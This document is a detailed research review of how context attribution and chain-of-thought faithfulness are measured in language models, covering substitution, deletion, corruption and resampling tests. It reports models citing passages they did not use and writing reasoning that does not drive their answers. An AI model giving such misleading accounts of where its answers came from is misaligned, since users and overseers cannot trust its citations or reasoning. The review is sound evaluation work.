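*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested how poorly removing a passage works when the model already knows what the passage says. The researchers trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and scored the same passages before and after. Three of the four scoring methods gave lower scores once the models had learned the material. The researchers then tried to use the methods to sort passages into those from the training texts and those the model had never seen, on the assumption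 that if removing a relevant passage hardly matters, the model must already know what it contains. The best method got 52 per cent of the labels right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The rule had little chance of working, because irrelevant and duplicated passages also get low scores. The labels are an imperfect standard too, because they record whether a passage was in the training texts, not whether the model used its memory for a particular answer.

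Substitution was already in use before chatbots became common. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced names, numbers and dates in passages and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio,

original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

On questions close to their training data, the models of the time tended to follow the passage when the fact was a name, but to give the original answer when it was a number or date. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6 per cent on one dataset and 8.5 per cent on another for a system that read several passages at once, as long as the passages reliably contained the answer. But a low ratio is hard to interpret because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may be relying on the passage over what it learned in training,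 or it may never have learned the original answer.

### How often models answer from memory

*Cited but Unused* applied the idea to six open models, using 800 questions per condition from ASQA, a set of factual questions, with five retrieved passages for each. The researchers looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one and asked again. They skipped numbers that also appeared in the question, because the model could have copied them from it. They also set aside the answers, about a fifth of the total, that contained neither the true number nor the false one.

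For example, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which shows that the model used the passages. When the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, the same model correctly answered that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
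| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a passage about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The two smallest often gave no citations. The 17 per cent in the first row is one claim out of six.

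The share of claims from memory rises with size within the Qwen family, although the differences between the three largest models are within the margin of error. The rise is probably partly because larger models can recall more facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2 per cent of claims came from memory when the model could produce the number without any passages, compared with 2.9 per cent when it couldn't. The model still followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 numbers it could produce unaided. Size doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Llama-3.1-8B used its memory about twice as often as the similarly sized Qwen model.

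The first version of the experiment gave higher rates because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" has 2029 in its text, a model can still read 2016 in the title, and the test then wrongly counts its answer as memory. The researchers discovered this when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles too, and dropping cases where the true number was still in the question, cut the rate from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 per cent for Llama. Any substitution test can go wrong in this way if the tester misses a copy of the original fact.

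The rates also depend on how false the new date is. The figures in the table come from moving dates by 18 to 40 years. Moving them by only 2 to 5 years lowered the rate to 4.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 per cent for the 14B model, while moving them by 120 to 200 years raised it to 16.3 and 17.6 per cent. Suppose the instruction on the drug's label to stop drinking grapefruit juice three days before the first tablet is changed to ninety years before. A model that had read "three days" off the original label might reject the new figure and answer "three days" from memory, and the test would wrongly suggest that its first answer had come from memory too. The smallest edits are therefore the best guide to what the model does with an unedited prompt.

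Qwen2.5-14B sometimes questioned the false fact. When the passages dated the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. In 140 of its records, about a quarter, it reported the false number, gave the one it recalled and disputed the source. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Even with edits of 2 to 5 years, the 14B model disputed the source in 7.9 per cent of its records.

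The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages because they contain the false number. Excluding them would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent. These answers also make the test harder to interpret, since a model that detects a possible error may not use the passages as it normally would. If even larger models detect the errors more often, testers will need subtler edits.

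### Support and dependence

Citation-checking software usually tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the claim. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees.

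The usual checker is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. *Cited but Unused* tested whether low entailment scores could identify claims made from memory. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen memory claim gets a lower entailment score than a randomly chosen passage claim. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The entailment model averaged 0.51 and was indistinguishable from chance on all six models. Three other entailment models did no better.

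The entailment models failed in this experiment because they missed a wrong date. The edits had removed the true number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims cited a passage containing their number, while 96.5 per cent of the cited passage claims did, so a checker that compared the numbers would have caught nearly all the memory claims. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, which leaves nothing for a checker to find. That doesn't fit the edited prompts, but it is a good explanation for unedited ones, where even a perfect checker would fail because the passage really does support the claim.

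A different test edits the passages to see whether the model changes its citation. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

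In three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, the model moved its citation to the planted words for 9 to 15 per cent of claims. In a fourth set, drawn from other web pages, it did so for 3 per cent. These rates need no correction for earlier citations, because the researchers planted words only in passages that the model had not cited for that claim. In another version, they planted words in passages that the model already cited for a different claim, and counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The model had cited these passages every time before the planting, so the 79 to 90 per cent rate afterwards is not evidence that the planted words attracted citations.

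This test shows that a model can choose a citation by matching wording rather than by where the answer came from. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have used the article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the plot summary contains the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. Wallat and colleagues used the same kind of test in 2024 and reported post-rationalisation in up to 57 per cent of citations. According to *Cited but Unused*, the 57 per cent figure came from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, so it isn't comparable with the 1.2 to 15.7 per cent found by substitution.

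Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B on questions with checkable answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third was slightly worse on one dataset. The experiment could have detected a difference of about seven percentage points. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the result is weak evidence of how they cite when they choose their own sources.

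van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation. They copied internal values of Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question matched a name in the document, and the model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the main influences. This suggests that the model partly decides what to cite separately from how it produces the answer, at least for short factual questions.

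### Detecting memory without an edit

Substitution requires generating a second answer for every claim, and it works only if there is a suitable item to replace. In *Cited but Unused*, about 70 per cent of ASQA answers contained a suitable number, compared with only 16.5 and 21.8 per cent in two other datasets. The researchers therefore used the substitution results as the reference for testing detectors that need less compute.

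Deletion did poorly. Leave-one-out scores had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which the researchers ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51.

The best detectors, with an average AUROC of about 0.79, scored only the disputed number. At the point where the answer gives 1037, the detector compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages in the prompt. If the model already assigned 1037 a high probability without them, the passages change little and the claim is more likely to have come from memory. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered the AUROC to 0.67, because most words in a sentence are unrelated to the date.

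In real use, nobody would know in advance which number to check. When the detector had to examine every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and pick the most suspicious one, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector is also better at identifying what the model could produce from memory than what it actually drew from memory. Among claims that the model could have produced unaided, where this distinction matters most, its AUROC was only 0.65. Because claims from memory are rare, most warnings would be false; at best, 45 per cent of the flagged claims came from memory.

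The probabilities with the passages already in the prompt were almost useless by themselves, but the model's internal values may contain more information. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take these values as input, to tell whether a model was using memory or context. To build training examples without false facts, the researchers first tested whether a model could supply a name missing from a Wikipedia passage. They removed the name from the text if the model could supply it, so that it had to come from memory, and otherwise left it in, so that it had to come from the passage.

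The best probes reached an F1 of 0.96. F1 is high only if both precision (the share of a detector's positive results that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) are high. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

A more serious worry is that in these examples the answer was in the prompt whenever the model needed the context and absent whenever it needed memory, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether the answer was there. To check, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. A simple linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. The linear probe therefore seems to detect more than the presence of the answer, but not reliably.

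When a fact was both stored in the model and stated in the passage, the linear probe attributed 87 per cent of answers to the passage. There is no independent way to tell whether the probe was right. The best available check is a prompt that replaces a stored fact with a false one, because the answer then shows which source the model used. On such prompts the probe's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81 for the three models tested, better than an earlier probe that other researchers had trained on such conflicts. A tester would still need to train a new probe for each model.

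### Replacing a word in a proof

Substitution can also test whether a conclusion follows from a premise the model couldn't have memorised. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, used 50 problems from ProntoQA, a collection of logic puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, the premises "bonkuses are bunkuses" and "Stella is a bonkus" imply that Stella is a bunkus. Each puzzle comes with a proof that lists the premises each step needs. Nakamura replaced one predicate (a word such as "bunkus") with a new invented word, ran GPT-4o again and checked which conclusions in its written reasoning changed.

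The main version replaces the word in every premise where it occurs. If "bunkus" becomes "zqbunkus", the conclusion should become "Stella is a zqbunkus", which shows that the step depends on the premise about bunkuses. Measured against the proofs, the test had an F1 of 0.806. The main baseline, which sampled five answers and checked whether they agreed, scored 0.343, but it never changes a premise, so it can't show which premises matter. A simpler comparison of text strings did almost as well as the full method, scoring 0.787.

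All 50 final answers were correct, but in 33 of the problems (66 per cent) at least one step appeared not to depend on a premise it needed. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning", but the Stella puzzle shows why that label is misleading. To test "Stella is a bonkus", the method replaces "bonkus" in both premises, giving "zqbonkuses are bunkuses" and "Stella is a zqbonkus". It still follows that Stella is a bunkus, so a model that reasons perfectly gives the same conclusion as before, and the test wrongly counts the step as not depending on the premise.

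All 33 cases involved premises that introduce an individual in this way, a blind spot that Nakamura acknowledges. The same would happen with the split drug label, where the enzyme CYP3A4 links the two halves. Renaming the enzyme in both halves leaves the conclusion unchanged, even for a model that relies on both. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, the share rose to 49 of 50 problems because that model set out its reasoning in a uniform way that triggered the blind spot.

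Replacing the word only in the tested premise avoids the problem. "Stella is a zqbonkus" no longer connects with "bonkuses are bunkuses", so the conclusion should fail. In this puzzle, the test found the dependency. But later steps also fail, including ones that don't use the premise directly. Combining the two kinds of replacement and filtering out these indirect failures raised F1 slightly to 0.819.

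Any edit also changes the wording, which can by itself change a model's answer. Nakamura checked for this by rephrasing premises without changing their meaning, which made little difference in such simple puzzles. In ordinary text, wording can matter a great deal. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions altered 14.9 per cent of a model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1 per cent. Without the second figure, a reader might have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

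This problem affects substituted dates less, because rewording alone is unlikely to make a model write that the iPhone came out in 1967. The risk is greater when the answer is just "safe" or "not safe", since a random change can look like the expected one. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice with this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The method can still detect real effects, as it found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

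## Deleting and corrupting written reasoning steps

A step in a model's chain of thought is harder to remove than a passage in its prompt, because later steps may already repeat the step's content. Suppose the chatbot in the grapefruit example writes three steps: the label warns against grapefruit juice, the leaflet gives the same warning, and so the combination is not safe. If a tester deletes only the first step, the second still contains the warning and the third still states the conclusion. The answer will almost certainly stay the same, even if the model wrote the conclusion only because it had written the first step.

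A tester can instead cut the text off at the step, or change the step and have the model regenerate everything after it. Each procedure gives a different meaning to "without the premise", and researchers using different ones have reported conflicting results for the same model.

### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later researchers have built on. The main model, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

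The early-answering test cuts each chain of reasoning after every sentence in turn and has the model answer immediately. The full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chatbot continued from there. In one question, 30 per cent of a population owned a television and 24 per cent of those owned at least four. The rewritten step changed 24 to 20, and the chatbot then calculated 6 per cent instead of 7.2. As 6 per cent was not among the options, it chose 4.67 per cent.

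Averaged over all positions in the chain, early answering changed about 44 per cent of answers on AQuA and 2 per cent on the easiest science set. Inserting mistakes changed 52 and 7 per cent, respectively. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because the chatbot wrote new reasoning after each mistake.

The other two tests checked whether the chain of thought helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the whole chain with rows of dots gave the model room for extra computation but didn't improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the chain barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in the wording.

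Written reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Yet LogiQA ranked second of the eight question sets in how often the answer changed when the model had to answer early or when a mistake was inserted into its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Their explanation is that a larger model can often answer without the reasoning. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to tell how the model reached its answers.

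### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define what such tests measure by adapting Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let S be a chain of thought and y the correct answer. Let S′ be the same chain up to step t, with a wrong version of step t and whatever the model then writes after it. A(S) and A(S′) are the answers the model gives when a tester makes it use each chain. The probability of necessity of step t is

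PN = P( A(S′) ≠ y, given that the model used S and answered y ).

This is the share of correct answers that would have gone wrong if the step had been wrong. The probability of sufficiency applies to the whole chain:

PS = P( A(S) = y, given that the model used another chain and did not answer y ).

This is the share of wrong answers that S would have put right. The probability that the step is both necessary and sufficient is

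PNS = P( A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y ).

A tester can't observe both answers in the same run, but Yu and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter if S always leads to y. The first condition then always holds, so PNS is 1 − P(A(S′) = y), which the tester can estimate by sampling rollouts. If three out of ten rollouts from the altered step still reach y, the estimate is 0.7. If S led to y only 90 per cent of the time, PNS could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how often both chains would fail to reach y in the same run.

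When the goal is to find a load-bearing premise, y should be the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Yu and colleagues use the correct answer because they want to shorten chains of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one version of their method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 per cent. But the method uses the correct answer to select which steps to keep, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that shorter chains are better.

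A tester can measure whether a single step is sufficient by treating it as the whole chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) does this with five sampled completions and a threshold of 0.8. It excludes any step that passes alone, because any set containing that step would look sufficient. Five samples give a rough estimate, so a step that leads to the answer 60 per cent of the time would still pass about a third of the time.

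### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simpler test to 16 models, most of them in wide use in early 2026. For a reply of n sentences, they wrote n prompts that each left out one sentence and n that each kept only one, and they included the question in every prompt. Here necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer when kept alone.

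When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, its reasoning had a necessity of 0.1 per cent and a sufficiency of 98.2 per cent. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered medical exam questions, its reasoning had a necessity of 1.7 per cent.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted 22 combinations of model and task into three modes:

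- In "genuine reasoning" (7 combinations), reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 points and necessity is above 20 per cent.
- In "scaffolding" (6), reasoning raises accuracy by as much, but necessity is low, so the individual sentences seem interchangeable.
- In "decoration" (9), reasoning helps little and necessity is low.

No combination had high necessity without a large gain in accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty take this as support for their scheme. Lanham and colleagues' results on LogiQA come close to a counterexample, although they come from different tests.

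The high necessity scores are doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the reviews, with 88.3 per cent necessity and 1.6 per cent sufficiency. There were only two possible answers and the review was still in the prompt, so even a model that guessed would have matched its original answer about half the time. A match rate of 1.6 per cent suggests most replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

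A faulty scoring program had already produced this pattern of low accuracy and high necessity once in the study. It initially gave Claude Opus 27 per cent accuracy and 73 per cent necessity on sorting news articles by topic. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, the figures were 86 and 3.5 per cent. Their final results still include a similar pair for Nemotron-Ultra on medical questions, with 26 per cent accuracy and 73 per cent necessity.

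The main example of scaffolding has the same weakness. Reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 94 points, with a necessity of only 1.4 per cent. But without reasoning, Kimi scored 3 per cent on the reviews, a two-way choice where guessing would score about 50. Basu and Chakraborty tried three other prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi scored zero each time. A score of zero suggests that Kimi's answers were missing rather than wrong.

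The low necessity scores are more reliable, because an unreadable answer would count as a change and raise them. They show that the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus usually stay the same when any one sentence is removed, but this could have uninteresting explanations. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could answer it again. The remaining reasoning also often contained the conclusion. The method ignores sentences shorter than 15 characters, which excludes "Answer: B" but not a full sentence naming the diagnosis.

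Deleting steps mattered more when the question was less clear-cut. For three models with low scores, necessity was 3 to 18 per cent on invented reviews with one clear cue, and 28 to 35 per cent on reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". The models may have been weighing the cues in their written steps, or they may have been so close to undecided that any edit could change their answers.

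### Minimal cores

Deleting one step at a time doesn't show how many steps a tester could remove together. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* defines a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer, and looks for one by greedy backward elimination:

1. Start with all T steps.
2. Try deleting each remaining step, and check whether the model still gives its original answer.
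3. Of the deletions that preserve the answer, make the one that does the least harm, for example by lowering the answer's log probability the least.
4. Repeat from step 2 until every possible deletion changes the answer.

The first round takes T checks, the second T − 1 and so on, so the total is at most T(T + 1)/2, which grows as O(T²). Ten steps need at most 55 checks, compared with 1,024 for testing every possible subset. The result is a minimal sufficient set, but a different sufficient set may be smaller.

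Across four models and six sets of questions, chains had 9.9 steps on average. The algorithm removed 46 per cent of the steps overall, 58 per cent for easy problems and 34 per cent for hard ones. The model kept its original answer in 86 per cent of cases. That figure should be 100 per cent, because the algorithm rejects any deletion that changes the answer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

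The paper compares the algorithm with random deletion to show that the algorithm finds the steps that matter. When each method removed about 40 per cent of the steps, the answer survived 84 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 57 per cent with random deletion. At 50 per cent, the figures were 79 and 47. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the algorithm keeps a line that states the answer, as it does in several of the paper's examples. Random deletion would keep such a line about 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, which is close to how often the answer survived random deletion.

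The three most important steps accounted for 65 per cent of measured necessity. To get this figure, the researchers calculated each step's leave-one-out score, set negative scores to zero and divided the sum of the top three scores by the total. If all the steps had mattered equally, three out of ten would have accounted for about 30 per cent. But duplicated steps, like duplicated passages, get scores near zero, which leaves a larger share for the other steps.

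A chain can also have more than one core. One of the paper's examples asks for a² + b² when a + b = 10 and ab = 21. Steps 2 to 4 expand (a + b)² and get 100 − 42 = 58. Steps 5 and 6 find that the numbers are 3 and 7, and get 9 + 49 = 58. The paper gives steps 2 to 4 as the core, but the smaller set, steps 5 and 6, should also be enough. As with passages, which set the algorithm finds depends on the order of deletion.

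A load-bearing step must be in every sufficient set. The two sets in this example have no step in common, so no step is load-bearing. A tester who looked only at the reported core would wrongly conclude that three steps are load-bearing.

Basu and Chakraborty tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K and report that deleting one sentence changed its answer 91 per cent of the time. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* tested the same model on the same benchmark and reports that 57 per cent of its steps could be removed together, with the answer unchanged in 94 per cent of cases. These results are hard to reconcile, since a chain in which nearly every sentence is necessary can't lose more than half of them and keep its answer. The discrepancy may come from the prompts or from how each program read the answers. The 91 per cent figure is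 more doubtful because that study shows other signs of unreadable answers. It is also one of the main results behind Basu and Chakraborty's claim that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, makes models depend on their written steps.

### Corrupting a step and making the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, start with a chain that led to a correct answer, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue. This avoids the problem of conclusions left over in later steps. Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test with inserted mistakes, but they asked for the final answer in a new turn, where the model could work out the question afresh.

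The corruption is a changed number or operator, or a false statement in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. Jia and Mu place it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain. The model may follow the error to a wrong answer, point it out and recover, or reach the right answer without mentioning it.

The researchers collected 21,238 continuations from Google's Gemma-2-9B on three sets of questions: GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma's accuracy on unedited questions was 86.5 per cent for GSM8K, 74.8 per cent for MMLU and 57.9 per cent for BBH. The table shows how often Gemma and two other small models followed the error.

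| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the sets they found harder, which fits Lanham and colleagues' explanation that models rely on reasoning when they can't easily answer without it. DeepSeek's model, whose training focused on reasoning, followed errors less often on most sets. Such training may teach a model to check its own steps, so a test that inserts mistakes can understate how much the model depends on its reasoning.

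The comparison between datasets has a flaw, because the original experiment changed numbers and operators only in GSM8K and used false statements in words for the others. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using BBH's multistep arithmetic problems as the hard counterpart to GSM8K.

| Type of corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
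| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed both types of error more often on harder problems. Jia and Mu's statistical model of 28,584 continuations attributes 98.8 per cent of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of edit. The second figure understates the effect of edit type in hard arithmetic, where changed numbers misled Gemma more than three times as often as false statements. On two other BBH tasks, logic and counting, changed numbers misled it slightly less often than false statements did.

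The cleanest evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and kinds of edit are the same. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 per cent of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent on the global facts subject. Some of these answers might have changed after any edit, and a comparison with paraphrases, like that of Yang and colleagues, would show how many. But Jia and Mu found that words from the corrupted step were more likely to reappear in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, so at least some of the errors spread from the edit.

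Another language model, Claude Haiku, helped label the continuations, and its labels depended heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu gave it four versions of the instructions for the 15,336 continuations in which the tested model had not followed the error. The share labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. The share that followed the error stayed the same, but only because Haiku didn't judge those continuations again.

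Two human annotators provided a more informative check. They agreed on all 500 continuations about whether the model had followed the error. In a random sample of BBH cases, they found that it had done so 24 per cent of the time. The original labels gave 44 per cent because the scoring program had misread answers that were words or option letters. The 40.9 per cent in the table is therefore probably too high, but the order of the three sets holds, since the annotators found 15 per cent for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

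### Editing rubrics and checklists

When a tester edits a step in ordinary reasoning, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of true-or-false items, each worth a certain number of points. If a tester changes an item from true to false, there is exactly one correct new grade. The other tasks used checklists for fact-checking, queries about tables and step-by-step records of what a computer program does.

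Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models. They measured how often a model's answer matched its own reasoning steps, and how often it matched both before and after they edited those steps. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. They conclude that models treat such steps as influential context but don't reliably base their answers on them.

That measure exaggerates the problem, because it requires a model's answers to match the steps both before and after the edit. A model that always used the rubric but added up the score wrongly one time in five would match its own rubric 80 per cent of the time, and both rubrics only 64 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. It is fairer to look only at the answers given after the edit. On average, these matched the edited steps less often than the original answers had matched the model's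 own steps, by about 6 percentage points for the chemistry rubrics, 15 for fact-checking and 16 for computer programs. For table queries, they matched about 19 percentage points more often.

Large models sometimes ignored the edit almost entirely. The largest was Qwen3-235B. Its answers matched its own record of a program 74 per cent of the time, but matched an edited record only 17 per cent of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could probably work out the result directly, and an answer that ignores a false record may be correct. But the same behaviour would be a failure for someone who edits a rubric to change a grade.

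Most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues see this as a sign that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But they could correct only steps the model had got wrong, and those cases may have been harder.

Telling the models to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth had mixed results. Training one of them, Qwen-3 8B, to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its score on the stricter measure from 52 to 73 per cent for the chemistry rubrics, but did not raise it for fact-checking. Having the model pass the steps to a program that applied the rule worked best, leaving a gap of less than 3 points in most cases. The program has no access to the original question, so the model only has to copy the edited steps correctly. This makes the answers follow the edits, but it doesn't show why the model had failed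 to follow them on its own.

### When the answer stays the same

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is replaced, this shows only that it could have done without the text, as with deleted passages. Researchers often infer that the model didn't use its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a standard measure based on this inference, which replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and scores the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it doesn't. But a model that can add 264 and 964 directly will answer 1,228 after three dots, even if it copied the sum from its written working the first time.

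Duplicated steps are the most obvious reason why the inference fails. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule them out by arguing that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 per cent, they conclude that k would have to be at least 1,000, which is absurd for judging a short review. But their inequality implies that k is at most 1,000. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the example with a² + b².

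A model may also correct a corrupted step. In some of Jia and Mu's continuations, the model writes that a number doesn't match the question and then reaches the original answer, so it must have read the corrupted step. If a model makes the same correction without comment, its text looks the same as if it had ignored the step, and telling the two cases apart would require looking at its internal values.

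*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports what may be further cases of repair. When the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o-based agent was reversed and the agent continued from there, its final answer stayed nearly the same in 92 per cent of general-knowledge cases and 96 per cent of science cases, but only 20 per cent of mathematical ones. When made to start by denying that humans cause climate change, it still reached essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", yet also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its earlier position. The evidence is thin, because the overall result is based on only 30 audited chains, although the paper describes a set of 500 queries.

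Unnatural text can mislead a tester because a model may discount a step that looks out of place, or change its answer because the text is unlike anything in its training. Lanham and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text explains the slight drop in accuracy on two question sets when they replaced the reasoning with dots. Basu and Chakraborty prove that their score measures causal effects, but the proof assumes that the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning. They defend this assumption by citing similar results from shuffled sentences, but shuffled reasoning is at least as unnatural. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of their corruptions, such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". A fairer test would use an on-policy edit, which is a replacement that the model would plausibly have written at that point.

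## Resampling the reasoning from each step

The simplest way to get an on-policy edit is to let the model write it, by resampling. A tester cuts the chain of thought just before a step, has the model continue from there many times and counts the final answers, then does the same from just after the step. If the two counts differ, the step changed which answers the model tends to reach. Resampling avoids the leftover conclusions and odd-looking text that make deletion and corruption hard to interpret. But it takes a lot of computation, and it reveals little about steps that the model would nearly always write.

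### Why one trace is not enough

A trace is the chain of thought from a single run. The same prompt can lead to many traces, each with its own probability. In a hundred runs of the grapefruit prompt, the chatbot might start from the label sixty times and from the leaflet forty times, and answer "not safe" in nearly all of them. Anyone who read just one of the sixty would think the answer depended on the label, but the other forty show that the model can also reach it from the leaflet.

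In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses at every token. At each position, they tried every likely alternative to the token the model had chosen and sampled continuations from each. On one HotpotQA question, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. After that token, nearly all the continuations ended in a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

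Some of these forks were at punctuation marks or spaces. A comma isn't a premise, so a fork there shows that the answer was partly a matter of chance, not that it rested on some claim. Resampling whole sentences is a better way to find such claims.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a sentence S in four stages:

1. Sample 100 rollouts from just after S, so that all of them contain it.
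2. Sample 100 rollouts from just before S, so that the model writes a new sentence, T, in its place.
3. From the second group, keep only the rollouts in which T differs in meaning from S.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

For the third stage, a small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half the replacements count as different by construction. Such vectors often capture the topic of a sentence better than its logic. The vectors for "the combination is safe" and "the combination is not safe" may be similar, in which case the filter would discard the most informative replacements.

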